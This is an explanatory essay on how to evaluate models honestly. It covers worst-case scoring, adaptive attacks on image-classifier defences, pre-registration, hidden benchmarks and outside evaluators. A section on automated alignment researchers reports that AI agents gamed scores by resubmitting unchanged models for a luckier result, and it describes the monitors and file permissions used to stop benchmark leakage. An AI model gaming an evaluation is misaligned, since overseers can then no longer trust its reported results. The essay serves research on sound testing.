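Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 0.5 on every level, so no level is harder than another. A tester runs it four times on each. By chance, it fails all four attempts on 1/16 of the levels, or 6.25%, and succeeds exactly once on 4/16, or 25%. The worst quarter of levels therefore contains the 6.25% with no successes and another 18.75% with one success, a score of 0.25. Their average is

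(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25)/0.25 = 0.1875

The tester would report a success rate of about 0.19 on the "worst" levels, when their true rate is 0.5. Gilewicz and colleagues got the same 0.19 in a simulation with 2,000 levels.

They correct this by cross-fitting. They run the policy on every level in two separate passes, use the first pass to find the worst levels, and use the second to score those levels. They then swap the passes and average the two results. Bad luck in one pass doesn't affect the other, so the expected score in this example is 0.5. Their simulation gave 0.49.

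Cross-fitting removes one error but leaves another that makes the policy look better than it is. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2 on a quarter of the levels and 0.8 on the rest, so the correct CVaR for the worst quarter is 0.2. With four runs per pass, some easy levels look hard by chance and are selected in place of hard ones. Scoring the levels on the same pass used to select them gives about 0.17, which is too low, while cross-fitting gives about 0.29, which is too high. With ten runs per pass, cross-fitting gives about 0.22. Testers who make claims about worst cases therefore need enough runs to identify those cases reliably.

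On the robot W01-TEK's easier levels, the best method's cross-fitted score on the worst quarter was 91.2%, the same as its overall average. Either no group of levels is consistently harder for that robot, or four runs were too few to identify one.

### Hard cases that are unrealistic or mislabelled

A program that searches for failures will also find cases that should not count, some of which may be outside the target population. A split can also be too harsh, as in the emoji task, where the model did worse than guessing on the maximum-distance split but better than guessing on new tweets. A company that estimated its average error from that split would have overestimated it.

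If an unusual floor could exist in a hospital, it is still a fair test of the claim that a robot never slides into anyone, but a search program can't determine whether the floor could exist there.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a hard test is fair by having people take it. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid online workers two unnamed groups of images and asked them to sort new images into the groups. The workers lost little accuracy when the new images showed unfamiliar members of a category, so the task still made sense to people. This check covered only the random splits, so the hardest splits would need a separate check.

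Wrong labels are more troublesome, because a correct answer to a mislabelled case counts as a mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are mislabelled. If a tester selects the 100 images on which the most models are marked wrong, many of those may be mislabelled.

Salaudeen and colleagues use their most-misclassified control to argue that OODSelect does more than collect difficult or mislabelled examples, but the control is weaker evidence against mislabelling than it seems. If one model classifies 70% of X-rays correctly and another 90%, they would appear to score 30% and 10% on X-rays whose labels are reversed. The better model would look worse, which is the pattern OODSelect searches for. The control would not reveal this, because nearly all models fail on the most-misclassified examples, leaving little variation in accuracy to correlate. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole X-ray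 result, but they could contribute to it. Asking radiologists to relabel a random sample of the selected images would help settle the question.

### Hard for which model?

Results on a set of hard cases may apply only to the models used to select it. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images with captions and had no training on these tasks. These models' accuracy on the selected examples had a strong positive correlation with their in-distribution accuracy, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because the in-distribution data may have been as unfamiliar to them as the selected examples, or they may have seen both during training.

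Networks with different designs also find different patterns easy. Atanov and colleagues compared agreement scores for two network designs and found a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary human labels, which suggests that the designs learn similar things. When they added labellings discovered with one design, the correlation fell to 0.17. A split that one design fails on may therefore be fairly easy for another.

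A published set of hard cases also loses value over time. Developers can train on similar cases, and a new model may have weaknesses that no earlier model had. Evaluators can instead search for hard cases again with each new model.

### Attacks fitted to each defence

Research on image classifiers went through this change. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that altering an image too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier misidentify it. Others soon proposed defences and often tested them with existing altered images or attack programs. Many defences scored well, partly because those attacks had been designed for undefended classifiers.

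The scores often collapsed when someone designed an attack for the particular defence, which is called adaptive evaluation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Papers on defences were then expected to include adaptive evaluation, but researchers did not always attack their own defences well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively.

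Careful evaluators now assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They state how much an attacker may change an image, design attacks for that specific defence (called adaptive attacks), and keep refining them after the first ones fail. They also run a common suite of automated attacks as a minimum and publish the model so that others can attack it. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, runs the same suite on every entry and can lower the result if an adaptive attack finds more failures.

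This practice treats a robustness score as provisional. For any permitted set of changes,

true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack found so far

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer, which sets a lower limit on the score under attack. Without such a proof, a high score is convincing only if people tried hard to lower it. Developers have a reason to stop searching for successful attacks early, so attacks by outsiders are better evidence.

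### The search covers only what the researcher supplies

Even the best attack tests only the kinds of change it is allowed to make. Santurkar and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to images. In their task with 13 broad categories, this training gave ResNet-50 almost no help in recognising new members of the categories. Its accuracy on them was 62.5% with ordinary training and between 61.2% and 63.0% with the defensive training.

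Adversarial splits have the same limit. On four of Søgaard and colleagues' seven tasks, new text was harder than the maximum-distance test set because it contained something that the original data did not. Time was one source of such differences. They trained one headline-writing model on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on news from 2004. The model trained on the later years scored 0.208 and the other scored 0.161. Simply copying the text scored 0.110, so using the older training data removed about half the benefit of training. One small cause was that newspapers had increasingly stopped writing "U.S." with full stops. This change had yet to spread when the older articles were written, so no split of them could have contained enough examples of it.

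Randomly generated levels cover more cases than a fixed dataset, but 10,000 of them can still miss a rare trap, and if the simulator can't produce the trap, more samples won't help. A search program given 500 dry hospital floors will find the slipperiest one, but the engineers will learn nothing from the search about wet floors.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several independent new samples where possible, and using adversarial splits when none are available. For the robot, that could mean asking the hospitals to nominate floors, including any where people or trolleys have slipped. The engineers could then run the search on that larger pool, which the hospitals would have chosen.

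## Fixing the test set before the results are known

Even if the hospitals choose the floors, the robot's engineers can still see a bad result on one ramp and decide the ramp was never a proper test. Pre-registration makes this harder to hide. Before running a study, researchers write down what they will test, how they will measure it and what they expect to find. They file this plan where someone else can confirm its date, and readers can later compare it with the published results.

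Medicine adopted preregistration early. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Psychologists followed after a large project repeated a group of published studies and reported in 2015 that 97% of the originals had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Registered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Registration is probably part of the reason, though careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

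Ordinary pre-registration doesn't require anyone to publish their results, so a company could register five trials, fail four and announce only the fifth. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the researchers have any results, so disappointing results still get published. But the journal has to find qualified reviewers for work that nobody has done yet, while pre-registration requires only a dated plan.

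### Registering a predictive model

Researchers can fix nearly everything in a drug trial before treating the first patient, but developers of a predictive model can't, because they have to try many versions and keep whichever does best on the validation data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes registering in two stages.

| When | What the researchers record |
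| --- | --- |
| Before any training or validation | The question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how they will build the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success, and the methods they will compare against |
| After choosing the final model, before testing it | The method and training details, whether they have already accessed the test data, any further analyses, and every change to the earlier answers |

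Before filling in the first form, researchers may check for missing values but may not examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. They may change their plan during training if they list the changes on the second form.

The early form matters because the definition of the problem can change a score a lot. In earlier work on social media, Hofman and others used one dataset to predict how widely people would share a post. A model that predicted only whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, R² was only about 35%. A researcher could try both tasks during validation and publish only the more flattering result, without misusing the test data.

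Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use the template. In 90-minute sessions, the students built models to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible inputs. Several found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem. Another had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the average, and kept to it even after deciding the most common value would be better. Hofman and colleagues think that without the template, several students would have tried both versions of the problem and let training performance decide.

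They also asked the students what they would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described changing the model, for example by shrinking the network or trying other combinations of inputs, and then going back to the test data. Without full disclosure, their final scores would have been too high.

This is the main evidence that the template may prevent biased estimates, and it is weak. The study had no comparison group, and the three students who would have reused the test data said so after filling in both forms. They had not learned from the form why they should use the test data only once. Withholding the data would have prevented reuse whether or not they understood the reason.

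Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that pre-registration has limits. Researchers can register a measure or a test set that has little to do with real use, and conditions can change after the test. Readers also have to compare the plan with the paper, and one student pointed out that a researcher could depart from a plan without anyone noticing.

### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed papers before the experiments were run, but AI research venues still did not require pre-registration in October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance. Vaccaro's paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, calls on conferences, journals and funders to make pre-registration standard for behavioural experiments on AI agents.

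These experiments are easy to repeat and vary. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present the result as robust. Vaccaro's template therefore includes the history of pilot tests, such as how many prompts the researchers tried before settling on one.

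Some teams now use software to enforce their plans. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that runs the experiment will not start unless the protocol is identical to the registered version. The researchers never reran a valid result to get a better one. When one run kept failing, they recorded in advance that the fifth attempt would be the last, and then reported the result as missing. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a frozen script opened each sealed test set exactly once. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) fixed the wording for failed predictions in advance, and used it when its first three criteria all failed.

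Other teams had less success enforcing their plans. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program written to enforce registration, but reports finding no evidence that it had ever run. The plan in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) was to keep all results hidden until sixty models had finished training, but the software scored each model as it finished, so the researchers saw outcomes before they corrected an error in a denominator and reached their verdict. They report no change to the scientific plan in response. The plan and the disclosure are both public, so readers can weigh the lapse.

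Registering a test plan proves less when the researchers already have some idea of the results. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a plan that fixed the candidate benchmarks, the rule for admitting each one and the sealed test cases. But the researchers acknowledge that they wrote it after two earlier studies had shown them which way the results were likely to go. They also kept the record in their own code repository, which is weaker evidence of the date than an outside archive because a repository's owners can rewrite its history.

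If the model under test is already public, nobody can prove that the researchers didn't run the test before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. One task was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the correct answer should be the later day half the time. They counted a combination as "hacked" if it picked the later day at least 53% of the time. The false effect disappeared on the next model in 32 of 44 hacked cases on this task and 17 of 23 on the other. The protocol also blocked six of seven hacks in an experiment that Thomas and colleagues registered themselves.

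The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Only 44 of the 184 valid results reached 53%, so a result picked at random would have fallen short 76% of the time, about as often as the next model did (73%). Most of these hacks therefore probably worked by luck, which testing on a new model removes. The experiment provides less evidence about prompts that push every model in the same wrong direction. A safety team could still use the idea by registering its tests before the model finishes training.

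### A hidden benchmark for automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) combines several of these safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model.

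The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured a method's improvement over the untrained model as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

Agents that try many methods against the same scores will adapt to those scores, so Chen and colleagues held out another benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour. It had to meet two criteria:

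- It probes the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents could see. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different mechanisms, and a cure for one may not cure the other.
- It comes from a different distribution, with a new domain or new scenarios, so that a method can't pass by fitting the familiar cases.

The same-mechanism rule suits a study of whether a fix carries over to new cases, but it narrows what the results can show. Success on the held-out deception benchmark is evidence that a model lies less under pressure, not that it is honest in general. Some held-out benchmarks also differ more from the visible ones than others do. The prompt injection benchmark moves to a setting where the model uses tools, while the power seeking benchmark consists of unseen games from a collection the agents were already optimising on.

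In all ten cases, the method with the best visible score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They point out that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set, and that the real test was a behavioural audit called Petri, in which one language model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation. The researchers had not used audit scores to choose these methods, so selection did not inflate those scores.

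In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with the goal of raising its audit score, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. The best attempt reached 65%, against 72% for the released model.

A hidden benchmark can show that a fix is too narrow. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks the agents had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

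### Frozen methods and lucky scores

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The system froze this text before any result existed and later attached it to the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing its score. A monitor also rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description.

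Freezing each method doesn't correct for the bias from choosing the best one. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, and the agents did better on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people had proposed ideas. But they caution that each agent score is the best of roughly 150, which biases it upwards, and that the people had no chance to revise their ideas. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

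For two kinds of misbehaviour, they also audited methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 respectively. The top-ranked methods were therefore little or no safer than those near the middle, as far as the audit could detect. Luck is one possible reason, but four methods for each kind of misbehaviour are too few to establish the cause.

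Chen and colleagues kept the held-out data under a separate user account that only the evaluation program could read. File permissions can't hide a public benchmark from agents with internet access, so they also relied on a monitor that checked each method's code for benchmark data. They write in the main text that the agents' briefing never mentions the held-out benchmark, but an appendix lists a note that one exists.

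A later check flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. An evaluator could remove this incentive by averaging all the scores a model receives.

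The researchers still made the choices that matter most for a claim of generalization. They picked the ten kinds of misbehaviour and, for each, a model with plenty of room to improve. They also picked the visible and held-out benchmarks and the audit's instructions and scoring rules. They designed the check for lost capabilities, which could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them.

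Chen and colleagues explain these choices, and most look sensible. But the frozen papers covered only the agents' methods. A dated list of every benchmark the researchers considered, with reasons for each rejection, would have applied the same discipline to their own choices. The wording of the claim also varies between the paper's title, which limits it to "well-characterized" failures, and Anthropic's page, which presents the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

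### Registered questions beside headline questions

Research on emergent misalignment has a registered test set that other teams can reuse. Besides the well-known open-ended questions, the original researchers fixed 48 more in advance, covering creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans, and medical advice.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both sets to check whether training a model to be more sycophantic also made it misaligned. The headline set has 24 questions, some of which ask for the answer in a data format or a code template. Baek and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Sycophancy training did not increase misalignment.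 This null result is more convincing because the headline questions are good at bringing out misalignment. The registered questions are better for estimating how widely a problem extends, because nobody picked them for their results.

Researchers can easily lose that advantage by combining the sets. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) pools all 72 questions into one score and calls a model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) combines the 48 registered questions with only eight others, while Saxena used just those eight. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 24% of headline questions and 3% of registered ones. Its score would be 24% on the eight questions, 10% on the pool of 72, 6% on the pool of 56 and 3% on the registered questions alone. Reporting the two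 sets separately avoids this confusion.

The label "pre-registered" applies only to the original study. Borrowing that study's questions helps because a later team can't tailor them to its own model, but the team may still choose its models, cutoffs and comparisons after seeing results.

### A registration for the hospital robot

A registration for a claim of safe generalization has to cover the choice of test sets as well as the analysis. Here is an invented example for the hospital robot, filed with an outside archive before any trials.

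| Item | Registered plan |
| --- | --- |
| Target population | All deliveries next year in the region's 120 hospitals, on any floor or entrance ramp, wet or dry |
| Candidate test sets | All 120 hospitals, listed by name. A public lottery after the filing date will select 12, with 250 ordinary deliveries at each. Each of the 12 will also nominate every floor where a person or trolley slipped in the past year, for 20 further runs per floor. |
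| Inclusion rule | The company will exclude a route only if the hospital has closed it to staff, and will decide this before the robot runs |
| Feasibility rule | A route is infeasible if a porter can't push a loaded trolley along it. Infeasible routes don't count towards the delivery rate but stay in the safety test, where stopping and calling for help counts as a success. |
| Primary measures | The average delivery rate, with equal weight for each hospital, and the number of uncontrolled slides |
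| Prediction | An average delivery rate of at least 90%, and no slides |
| Duty to report | Results for all 12 hospitals and every nominated floor, including abandoned runs. If the robot slides even once, the company will publish the sentence "The robot did not meet its safety prediction." |

The feasibility rule depends on what a porter can do, so the company can't make a floor count as "impossible" by building a worse robot. Weighting the hospitals equally stops the company from raising the average by running extra deliveries where the robot does well. If success rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the average is about ±6 points, however many deliveries the robot makes at each hospital.

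The prediction of no slides is harder to confirm. Even if the robot completes all 3,000 ordinary deliveries without sliding, its true slide rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence, or higher if slides cluster on particular floors. The company should report results from the nominated floors separately, since those floors were chosen to be harder than average.

For a language model, the same table would list benchmarks or sources of conversations instead of hospitals. Developers would also need to register details that had no equivalent in the robot trial. Vaccaro's template includes the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, which model grades the answers, and how refusals are treated. If developers could decide after seeing the results whether a refusal counts as safe, as a failure or as missing data, they could change the score without dropping any tests.

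### Easy tests, exploration and ageing

The company could also have registered its original four dry floors, followed the plan and reported 98%. Registration would show that the company hadn't dropped bad results, but its claim "Handles hospital floors" would be just as inflated. A registered report helps with this problem because reviewers can ask about wet floors before the trials begin.

Registration can also get in the way of discovery, because engineers searching for the floors where a robot fails have to change direction as they see results. One of the students in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that the template would have ruled out an earlier project on how neural networks behave, then realised that the project was exploratory and didn't need registering. The engineers can search freely at some hospitals, then register a claim and test it at others. They can also register an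 adversarial rule, such as "test the tenth of floors with the least friction", without knowing which floors it will select. All this takes time and test sites that a small team may not have. *Reproducibility* mentions that researchers who pre-register report more stress and longer projects, though they generally recommend the practice.

Registered tests also become less useful over time. Once a team has opened a test set, its members know what is in it, which is why *Readable Is Not Steerable* retired its own. The 48 questions on emergent misalignment are public, so future models may train on them or on discussions of them. A registered rule for choosing tests stays useful longer than a registered list, because it can produce new tests. The robot company could hold the same lottery every year and get new floors each time, though it would have to revise the rule if hospitals began using the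 robot outdoors.

Hofman and colleagues expect pre-registration to matter less where new data arrive continually, because users will eventually expose a model that was tuned to its test. If the claim is that a robot is safe, users may discover the problem only after the robot has hit someone.

### Letting someone else choose the test

A company can also let people who gain nothing from a high score choose the tests. Suppose the engineers want to show that a new controller slides less than the old one. In a blinded trial, a computer picks the controller for each run at random, and neither the technician who wets the floor nor the person who judges the result knows which one is running. If they knew, a technician who hopes the new controller does better might mop a little more lightly before its runs, or a judge might excuse a small skid, without meaning to cheat.

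Blinding makes the comparison between controllers fairer, but it doesn't affect which floors are in the trial. Blinding can also fail if the new controller moves in a recognisable way. The hospitals' safety officers could choose the floors and keep them secret until the day of the trial, while the registration fixes how everyone will count the results.

Outside evaluators of AI models have begun to play a similar role. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published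 both its original and its updated assessment and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed, much as they can with an amended registration.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced closer arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic described giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

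These limits affect how much an independent assessment adds. If a company and an assessor agree on a scope that excludes some kind of use, even an honest assessor can miss the failures there. A redaction may hide which tests produced a result, and a delayed report may arrive after customers have started using the model. Assessors also depend on companies for future access, which could make them reluctant to push for an awkward test. Assessors could reduce these problems by filing a dated list of the tests they plan to run, including any the company refused to allow, so that readers can count the results that never appeared.
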